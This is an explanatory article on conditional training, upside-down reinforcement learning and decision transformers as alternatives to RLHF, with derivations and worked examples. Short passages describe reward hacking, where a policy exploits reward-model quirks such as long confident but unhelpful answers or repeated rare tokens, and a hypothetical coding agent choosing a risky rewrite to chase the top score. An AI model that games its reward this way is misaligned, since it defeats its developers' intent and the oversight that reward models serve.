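# Conditional training and reward-conditioned prediction as alternatives to RLHF

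## Language models as predictors, and how RLHF trains them

Conditional training is a method for getting a language model to produce a chosen kind of text, usually text that people rate well. Developers label each piece of training text with its quality or reward, and train the model to predict the text given the label. When they use the model, they put the good label before the request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a better-known method with the same goal. Developers first build a score from human judgements, then change the model so that its outputs score higher. Both methods depend on the model's ability to predict text. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT, and by 2026 it is one stage in a longer training process.

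### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out:

$$P_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P_\theta(w_1) \cdot P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

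Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text in order, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, added up over the text and averaged over the training data:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\underset{\text{texts}}{\text{average}} \big[ \log P_\theta(w_1) + \log P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) + \cdots + \log P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1}) \big]$$

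The loss at a position is about 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, not when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token. Suppose an opening occurs ten times in the data, followed seven times by token A and three times by token B. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61 there, while a model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average loss of about 0.76.

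The general statement uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence of the model from the data plus a constant that depends only on the data. Lowering the loss therefore brings the model's distribution closer to that of its training text, including the bad text. Here, a predictor is a model trained only in this way.

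### Why a prompt acts as a condition

A model that assigns a probability to every text also determines the probability of each continuation of a given opening. If x is the opening and y is the continuation, then P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x). Generating text token by token after x samples from this distribution. Fixing part of the text and sampling the rest is called conditioning.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people might use predictors safely, describes prompting a model as conditioning on the prompt's tokens having appeared in the world. A good predictor then has to account for things the prompt leaves out. In the paper's example, if buried treasure is discovered in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely already there yesterday. Similarly, a prompt that opens like a page from a medical journal makes a careful continuation more probable,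 even without an instruction to be careful.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition only on what the model could observe, never on the facts behind it. A prompt can contain the words "written by an expert", but plenty of text with those words at the top was not written by an expert. The same limit applies to labels. Conditioning on the label "good" means conditioning on a person or program having marked the text as good, rather than on the text being good.

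### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the capital of France, and a base model may well continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. In another test, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about a governor, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009.

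Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained parameters on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, instruction fine-tuning, the data are requests with good answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, though usually only the answer's tokens count towards it. Each step also changes the parameters less. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, the peak learning rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but of a much narrower body of text.

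### RLHF step by step

The RLHF recipe that later work treated as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). They started from GPT-3, a base model, and called the result InstructGPT. They argued that GPT-3's training objective, predicting the next token on a web page, is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

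The first step was ordinary instruction fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote the kind of answers the team wanted, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.

The second step produced the score. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. A reward model, itself a language model, therefore rates outputs during training in place of people. To reduce the inconsistency, the human raters compare answers instead of giving marks. For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

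The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Its training assumes that the difference between two such numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice.

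This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Because comparisons alone do not establish that a score of 3 is "good", anyone who turns reward-model scores into labels for conditional training has to choose a cut-off.

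The score is also not especially precise. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from some groups of contractors, the models correctly predicted another group's choices about 70% of the time.

In the third step, the team trained the language model to increase this score. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Here, an action is a whole answer. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For InstructGPT, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts without human-written answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from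 Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer variant in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

The objective has two parts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ r(x, y) \big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

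The first part is the expected reward of the policy π. The second, the KL penalty, subtracts an amount that grows as π moves away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. The number β scales this penalty, so a smaller β lets training move π further from the reference model to increase reward. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under π than under the reference model. An answer that is 20 times as likely has a penalty of about 3β.

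The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the quality of an answer. It learned from answers typical of the early model, and Ono and colleagues note that it becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from those answers. Beyond a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Lambert mentions long, confident but unhelpful answers, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Most implementations of RLHF in 2026 still use a KL penalty of this kind.

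RLHF worked well enough to explain why it spread. The contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the expected-reward term doesn't measure how often a text occurs, so the resulting model has no longer been trained only to predict text.

### Offline and online training

Pretraining and instruction fine-tuning are offline, meaning that the model trains on a dataset fixed in advance and not on its own outputs. The third step of RLHF is online because the policy trains on answers it generates during training. In the InstructGPT recipe, the second and third steps can also alternate. Raters compare answers from the newest policy, and the team trains a new reward model on those comparisons. Basic conditional training is offline because it needs only labelled text.

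Online training takes more compute than training on a fixed dataset, because new text must be generated and scored throughout, and it gives the policy repeated chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But a fixed dataset may be very different from anything the model currently produces, and training on it can damage the model's other abilities. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which models forgot less of their earlier tasks after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers separately tested two possible causes, that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs and that it also makes bad answers less likely. They found that training on the model's own outputs accounted for the difference, and that making bad answers less likely had no discernible effect.

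### Conditioning and maximizing: an invented example

Some alignment researchers still wanted to keep the model a predictor because prediction is a simple objective, and Hubinger and colleagues argued that training is more likely to instil a simple objective faithfully than a complicated one. These researchers also hoped to direct the model by choosing what to condition it on, without optimizing it against a flawed reward model.

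An invented example shows how much the two procedures can differ. A base model has four possible answers to a question, and a rater has some chance of calling each one good.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance of a "good" rating | Conditioned on "good" | Maximized, β = 0.2 | Maximized, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0 |
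| Third | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 1 |

To condition on "good", we can sample 1,000 answers from the base model and keep only those that raters call good. On average, 365 remain: 50 copies of the first answer, 150 of the second, 120 of the third and 45 of the fourth. Dividing each count by 365 gives the fourth column. A predictor trained on the 1,000 labeled answers would learn the same probabilities. The fourth answer is still the least likely, despite having the best rating. The second is the most likely, although two others have better ratings, because the base model already gave it fairly often.

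If the reward is the chance of a good rating and β is zero, the best policy always gives the fourth answer. It earns a good rating 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the conditioned model and 37% for the base model. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a supervised alternative to RLHF, describes the general case, in which a model trained without the penalty puts all its probability on one optimal sequence.

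With β at 0.2, the collapsed policy incurs a penalty of about 0.60 because it makes the fourth answer 20 times as probable as it was. Its objective falls to 0.30, below the 0.37 for the unchanged model. The best policy now spreads its probability as shown in the fifth column and gets a good rating 73% of the time. It resembles the conditioned distribution, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why by showing that the best policy is a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

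Finally, suppose the raters are wrong about the fourth answer, which looks good but never is. The unpenalized maximizer then never gives a good answer, while the conditioned model gives one 48% of the time and the penalized policy 49%. With these numbers, the damage comes from leaving out the penalty, and conditioning has no advantage over a policy that keeps it.

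## 2017–2022: Control codes, upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers

Several years before anyone proposed conditional training as a substitute for RLHF, developers conditioned text on labels to control its style and topic. Reinforcement learning researchers then applied the same procedure to rewards, hoping to learn good behaviour from records of mostly mediocre behaviour. In doing so, they found most of the weaknesses that conditional training still has.

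### Labels on text

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a language model on 2.77 million sentences from about a million Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, with six labels for every sentence. Four labels described style, such as the length of the sentence and whether a professional critic wrote it. The other two described content: the aspect of the film under discussion, and whether the reviewer's rating was positive, neutral or negative. At every step, the model received the previous word and a vector c that encoded the six labels. The training loss is the same as in ordinary next-token prediction, and the only change is that each word's probability also depends on c.

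Giving the model the labels lowered its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 24.4 to 23.3 on sentences outside the training data. When Ficler and Goldberg gave it wrong labels, perplexity rose to 27.5 for personal voice but only to 24.3 for sentiment. Noise in the sentiment labels probably contributed to the smaller rise, because the researchers labelled each sentence according to the rating of the whole review, including any complaints in a favourable review.

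They also tried training a separate model only on sentences with the desired labels. When they asked for one or two common properties, the separate model often predicted better. As they added properties, it had too few matching sentences to learn from, and the conditioned model predicted better because it had learned from the whole dataset. Later work on rewards faced the same choice between labelling all the data and training only on the good part.

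Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) applied conditional training on a larger scale in *CTRL*, a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code in front of each training sequence. Most codes took little work to assign because they recorded where the text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. For web pages the address served as a code, so a user could invent an address containing a date and a topic, and CTRL would write a page to match. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a frightening scene with the horror code and a satisfied customer's review with the reviews code.

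CTRL had something close to a reward label, since the Amazon reviews in its training data came with ratings and a user could add a rating to the control code. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a paper on a rival way of steering text, used high and low ratings to get positive and negative passages from CTRL. But reviewers had rated the product rather than the writing, so a five-star label selects for praise, which may be badly written.

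### Upside-down reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning outside language, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The record of one episode is called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many standard methods learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a state or action, and then favor actions with high estimates.

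Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). Instead of predicting the return from the action, the agent takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. A tutorial, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), writes the simplest version as the loss

$$L = \lVert a - \pi(s, r) \rVert^2$$

where a is the action in the record, s is the state, r is the reward that followed, and π(s, r) is the action the model predicts. This is ordinary supervised learning. To use the model, one sets r to the maximum.

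In fuller versions, the input is a command, such as "earn a return of 50 within 20 steps". Failed attempts are still useful for training. If an agent tries for 50 and earns 12, the developer labels its trajectory as a correct example of how to earn 12. Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine had the same idea in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), and Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues tested Schmidhuber's version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

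An agent can keep improving by collecting episodes, labelling them with the rewards they achieved, retraining, and then conditioning on higher rewards. Kumar, Peng and Levine expected exploration to be a major problem. The loss does not push the agent to behave better than it did in the collected episodes, so improvement depends on chance and on the network generalizing to higher rewards, which they thought it would do only sometimes.

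### The decision transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) combined the language-model and reinforcement-learning approaches by training a GPT-style transformer on recorded trajectories, with no further interaction with the environment. They noted that conditional text generators mostly use labels that stay constant, whereas the reward still to be earned changes at every step.

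Their label is therefore the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from the current step t to the last step T:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3. The model receives the episode as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for each step:

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T$$

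Each element becomes one token. The transformer reads the latest K steps, or up to 3K tokens, with K between 5 and 50 depending on the task. At each state token it predicts the action that came next in the record. For games with a fixed set of moves, the loss is the cross-entropy familiar from language models:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\underset{\text{data}}{\text{average}} \big[ \log P_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t) \big]$$

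For robots, whose actions are continuous, the team used squared error instead. The network could also predict states and returns, but training it to do so did not improve its performance.

At run time the true return-to-go is unknown, so the user picks a target. The model takes the target and the first state and outputs an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, the program subtracts the reward from the target, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. With a target of 5 and a first reward of 2, the model conditions its second action on 3. Chen and colleagues set the target near the best return in the data for the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and at about five times that return for Qbert and Seaquest.

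They mainly compared their method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions with little data behind them. They also compared it with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without any reward label. The Atari data were 500,000 steps, 1% of those an earlier agent had gone through in training. The locomotion data came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded trajectories, and covered three simulated robots at three levels of data quality.

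| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Locomotion, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

A score of 100 matches a professional player on Atari and an expert policy on locomotion. The decision transformer did better on average, but it beat CQL on only five of the nine locomotion datasets and lost on the other four, and on Qbert it did no better than plain imitation. Its Breakout score varied by 97.5 points across three training runs, which is more than its lead in that game. The team copied the CQL scores for these tasks from earlier papers instead of rerunning the method.

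The decision transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues modified three of the locomotion datasets to give the whole return at the last step. On the best of these, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Rated text is similar, since a rater usually scores an answer only once it is complete.

Some of the decision transformer's benefit came simply from favouring good episodes. On eight datasets of medium quality, imitating only the best 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. On the small Atari datasets, the decision transformer did much better, scoring 267.5 on Breakout against 28.5 for imitation. As with the film reviews, conditioning helped most where filtering left too little data to learn from.

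Chen and colleagues conjectured that the decision transformer needed no deliberate pessimism because it does not optimize against any learned estimate. Value-based methods search for actions with high estimated values, so they tend to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Alignment researchers later built a safety argument on much the same point.

### Training on the model's own attempts

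A model trained on a fixed dataset is limited by what the dataset contains. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) added a second training stage in which the model acts and learns from the results. This stage starts with a buffer of the best recorded trajectories. The model attempts an episode with a target of twice an expert's return. The program then relabels the episode with the return it achieved, replaces the oldest trajectory in the buffer with it, and trains the model on samples from the buffer before the next attempt.

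The loss is still supervised and makes the recorded actions more probable given their labels. Zheng and colleagues added a lower bound on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over actions, so that the model would keep trying different actions. A version that always took its single predicted action became unstable, and a version without relabelling soon stopped improving.

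After 200,000 steps of practice, the online decision transformer's total score over eight locomotion datasets rose by 49.7 points to 605.0. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, started higher but gained only 5.6 points, ending at 597.7. However, more than 60% of the online decision transformer's gain came from one dataset, and its score fell slightly on two others.

Practice also weakened the label's effect. Before practice, a higher target led to a higher return over a wide range. Afterwards, almost any target gave about the same return, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. This matters little if the user only wants the best behaviour, but the user can no longer choose between behaviours by changing the target.

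*A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no work that trained a decision transformer purely online, without any pretraining. It attributed this to the training data, which would change too much as the model changed.

### Mistaking luck for skill

A hypothetical bet illustrates the best-known failure. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives a reward of 10 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5. The training data contain 1,000 episodes from an agent that chose each action half the time.

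| Action | Episodes with return 0 | Episodes with return 1 | Episodes with return 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Gamble | 475 | 0 | 25 |

A user who wants the best result asks for a return of 10. Every episode with that return was a gamble, so the model gambles every time and earns 0.5 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if the user had asked for 1.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the data-collecting agent took action a in state s, and g the return the user asks for. With unlimited data, the trained policy is

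$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

For the gamble this is 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.025 = 1, and for the safe action it is zero. The result would be the same if the agent had gambled in only one episode in a hundred, because the safe action never yields 10. The prediction is correct, since the agent must have gambled in any episode that yielded 10, but it is a mistake to use it to choose actions.

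Labelling episodes by a threshold works better here. If "good" means a return of at least 1, the good episodes are 500 safe ones and 25 gambles. The model then plays safe 95% of the time and earns about 0.98 on average. So whether the method works can depend on the cut-off.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a harsher bet, in which conditioning on even a modest return fails. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5, and it accounts for a third of the episodes with a return of 1. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the losing action a third of the time and averages −0.17. When they trained a decision transformer on this bet, its best score over a range of target returns was −0.02, while CQL scored a perfect 1.0.

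Paster and colleagues found the same effect in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The decision transformer reached the goal 57% of the time, compared with 70% for CQL. Raising the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not help, nor did using small networks without a transformer. They argue that the usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem because Atari games and simulated robots respond almost identically every time to the same actions.

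They also proved when the method does work. A model can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing that outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 in the bet doesn't meet this condition, because we can infer from it that the gamble paid off.

Their method, ESPER, follows from the theorem. It groups trajectories so that group membership is independent of the environment's randomness, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the invented bet, safe episodes would get the label 1 and all gambles would get 0.5, whether they won or lost. Conditioning on the highest label then selects the safe action. ESPER reached the goal in 81% of the 2048 games. However, the developer must first learn a good model of the environment, which is much of the work that conditioning was supposed to avoid. Some later robot systems condition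 on a related estimate, the advantage, which compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.

### Coverage, recombination and targets beyond the data

Luck is not the only obstacle. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the average result can fall short of the return requested. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let ε be the largest chance that the environment departs from its normal response to an action, and α the share of recorded episodes that earned the requested return. If the program lowers the target by each reward received, then

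$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero, and the model achieves the return the user requests, given unlimited data and at least some episodes with that return. Small departures from predictability are harmless only when such episodes are common. With ten steps and an ε of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.4 if half the recorded episodes earned the requested return. If one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no episode can earn more than 10.

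Changing the target does not always help. In one of their examples, adapted here with round numbers, one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, but the recorded agent took the better action in only 10% of episodes. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success chooses between them evenly and succeeds 50% of the time. If the model were retrained on data gathered this way, it would choose the better action 90% of the time in the next round. Repeated retraining can therefore correct an unhelpful starting distribution, but in the bet it would only lead to more gambling.

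With limited data, the main difficulty is coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a predictable environment in which the model learns to choose the better of two paths only from episodes with a very high return. The chance of recording such an episode is at most 10^(-H/2), where H is the number of steps, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. A value-based method avoids this problem because it needs data on each individual step, not a whole episode in which every step went well.

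The same difference explains why return conditioning is poor at combining parts of different episodes, which the literature usually calls stitching. Suppose recorded episodes from a starting point A either pass through M and turn left, earning 1, or pass through N, earning 2. Episodes from another point, B, pass through M and turn right, earning 5. The best plan from A is to go to M and turn right, though no recorded episode from A did so. A value-based method learns that M can lead to 5 and carries this value back to A. A return-conditioned model is trained only on returns of 1 and 2 from A, so a request for 2 sends it through N.

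Chen and colleagues reported some recombination. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 points and had it generate short routes. About 16% of the routes joined pieces of different walks. This is consistent with the theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who claim only that return conditioning cannot recombine episodes in general, even with unlimited data. A network can still generalize across similar episodes, and random walks on a small graph cover most of the useful steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the inability to recombine episodes in general "the central limitation" of decision transformers and devotes a section to variants designed to get around it.

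A user at A could still ask for 5. But the formula divides by the probability of the requested return, which is zero there, so the data do not determine an answer and the result depends on how the network extrapolates. On Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got returns above the best in the dataset by asking for more. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zheng and colleagues found that the return levelled off as they raised the target. When they varied the target used during practice, results held steady up to about twice the expert's return and then declined slightly. A high target seems fairly harmless in these tests, but raising it further does not reliably improve behaviour.

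### Instability in upside-down reinforcement learning

Repeated training can also diverge, as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) showed with a single-step environment in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. An agent is told to reach place 0 half the time and place 1 the other half. It has two actions, one for each place. Each action leads to the matching place with probability 0.6 and to the other place with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, and succeeds 60% of the time.

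Suppose the agent already follows this policy, and half its actions aim for place 0 and half for place 1. After relabelling, 60% of the episodes that ended at place 0 contain the matching action, and the other 40% contain an action that aimed for place 1 and missed. Retraining on these episodes teaches the agent to choose the matching action only 60% of the time, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. It stays at 52% in further rounds. More data would not help, whereas standard reinforcement learning would find the best policy in this case.

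Schmidhuber's original paper treated random environments separately and reserved this loop for predictable ones. Later researchers used it more widely, often with good results. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) explain these results by showing that, under certain conditions, the loop ends up close to the best policy when the environment is close enough to predictable. They prove this more generally for a version that approximates the online decision transformer. Away from predictable environments, a very small change in the environment can abruptly change performance. Their proofs cover finite environments and do not account for errors from neural networks or small samples.

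### A comparison with reinforcement learning in 2026

The online decision transformer showed that supervised training could improve a policy through practice, but applying reinforcement learning to the same networks has since worked better. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan et al., 2024) added TD3, a value-based algorithm, to the supervised loss. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) summarizes why this helps. The supervised loss teaches a model how its action should change with the target return, but to improve, the model needs to know how the return changes with its action. This problem is worse when the starting data are poor.

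Luo and Zhu dropped the supervised loss during practice and instead adapted PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and GRPO, which scores each of several attempts from the same starting point against their average. They first had to remove relabelling, because both algorithms compare an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old policy that produced it. If the agent acted with a target of 100 and the program later changes that target to 30, the comparison uses probabilities for a situation that never occurred, and training becomes unstable.

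The averages below are on scales where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Tasks and starting data | Before practice | Supervised practice | Supervised with TD3 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random behaviour | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium quality | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Object manipulation | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
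| Maze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

Supervised practice barely improved on random data and made manipulation worse. PPO was unreliable, scoring zero on one maze dataset and 0.2 on one manipulation dataset. PPO and GRPO also used several times to tens of times more interaction with the environment than the other methods, which used nearly a hundred times more parameter updates. Zheng and colleagues had designed their method for cases where interaction is limited, so these scores don't show which method learns most from each attempt. With enough interaction, though, reinforcement learning reached scores that relabelling and imitation did not reach on the same tasks.

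### Which failures matter for text

Generating a single text answer avoids the worst of these problems. Each token the model writes is added to the text, so the environment is fully predictable even if every token counts as a step. Prompts vary, but the theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows for random starting points. If a fixed reward model assigns the labels, the same answer always gets the same score, so random variation in scoring can't make a poor answer look good. The reward model can still be wrong, but it makes the same error each time, so averaging repeated scores would not remove it.

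Individual human ratings involve luck. A generous rater sometimes approves a poor answer, and the model then learns it as an example of "good". With a yes/no label, this weakens the method's effect but doesn't reverse it. Conditioning multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of approval, so the average chance of approval cannot fall. The bet went wrong because only lucky episodes could earn its top label. A developer who collects one rating from 1 to 10 for each answer, and then asks the model for a 10, comes closer to that situation.

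Language models need coverage in their training data just as much. If the data contain hardly any good answers to hard questions, the model has few examples labeled "good" to learn from there and must generalize from easier questions. A target above anything in the data is as undefined for text as it is for robots. Combining the good parts of different answers is also partly a problem. A single label for a whole answer does not show which half was good, so a strong opening with a wrong conclusion counts as bad throughout. A language model that has learned from millions of other texts may still join a good opening to a good ending, but the label does not directly train it to do so.

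The other failures return once the model acts over many steps. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with real randomness, because the model doesn't control the other person's replies. Web searches, software tools and other people's code add more randomness. An agent fixing a program might choose between a careful repair that usually earns a decent score and a hasty rewrite that usually fails but occasionally earns the highest score. If only the rewrite can earn the highest score, asking for that score leads the agent to choose the rewrite, as in the bet.

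Successful examples are also scarcer when episodes are long. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of its 20-step episodes contain no mistake, but only about 0.003% of its 100-step episodes do, or roughly one in 38,000. Combining parts of different episodes then becomes much more valuable, since one failed attempt may find the cause of a fault and another may contain a sound repair. Training on whole-episode labels alone gives a model no general way to put the two together.

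## 2022: Whether RLHF with a KL penalty is already a form of conditioning

In the invented example of four answers, the policy with a KL penalty was close to the base model conditioned on a "good" rating. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley proved that the match is exact for one choice of reward. The two methods can therefore have the same ideal end point, so anyone who prefers conditioning to RLHF has to point to some other difference between them.

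### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, with π₀ as the reference model and r(y) as the reward for answer y, the RLHF objective given earlier becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Now define a distribution that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β):

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

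Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in J, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, so raising J is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, which makes π\* the best policy. This policy is the Bayesian posterior that Korbak, Perez and Buckley described, with exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

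### When the best policy is the conditioned model

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the chance that a rater calls the answer good, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is simply P(good | y), Z is the overall chance of a good rating, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{good})} = P(y \mid \text{good})$$

In the four-answer example, Z is 0.365, the share of answers that passed the filter. The conditioned model reaches the highest possible J, log 0.365 or about −1.01. The unchanged base model gets −1.40. A policy that always gives the fourth answer earns the most reward but gets −3.10, because its KL penalty is log 20, or about 3.00.

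Other values of β raise each chance of a good rating to the power 1/β before multiplying.

| Answer | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1 |
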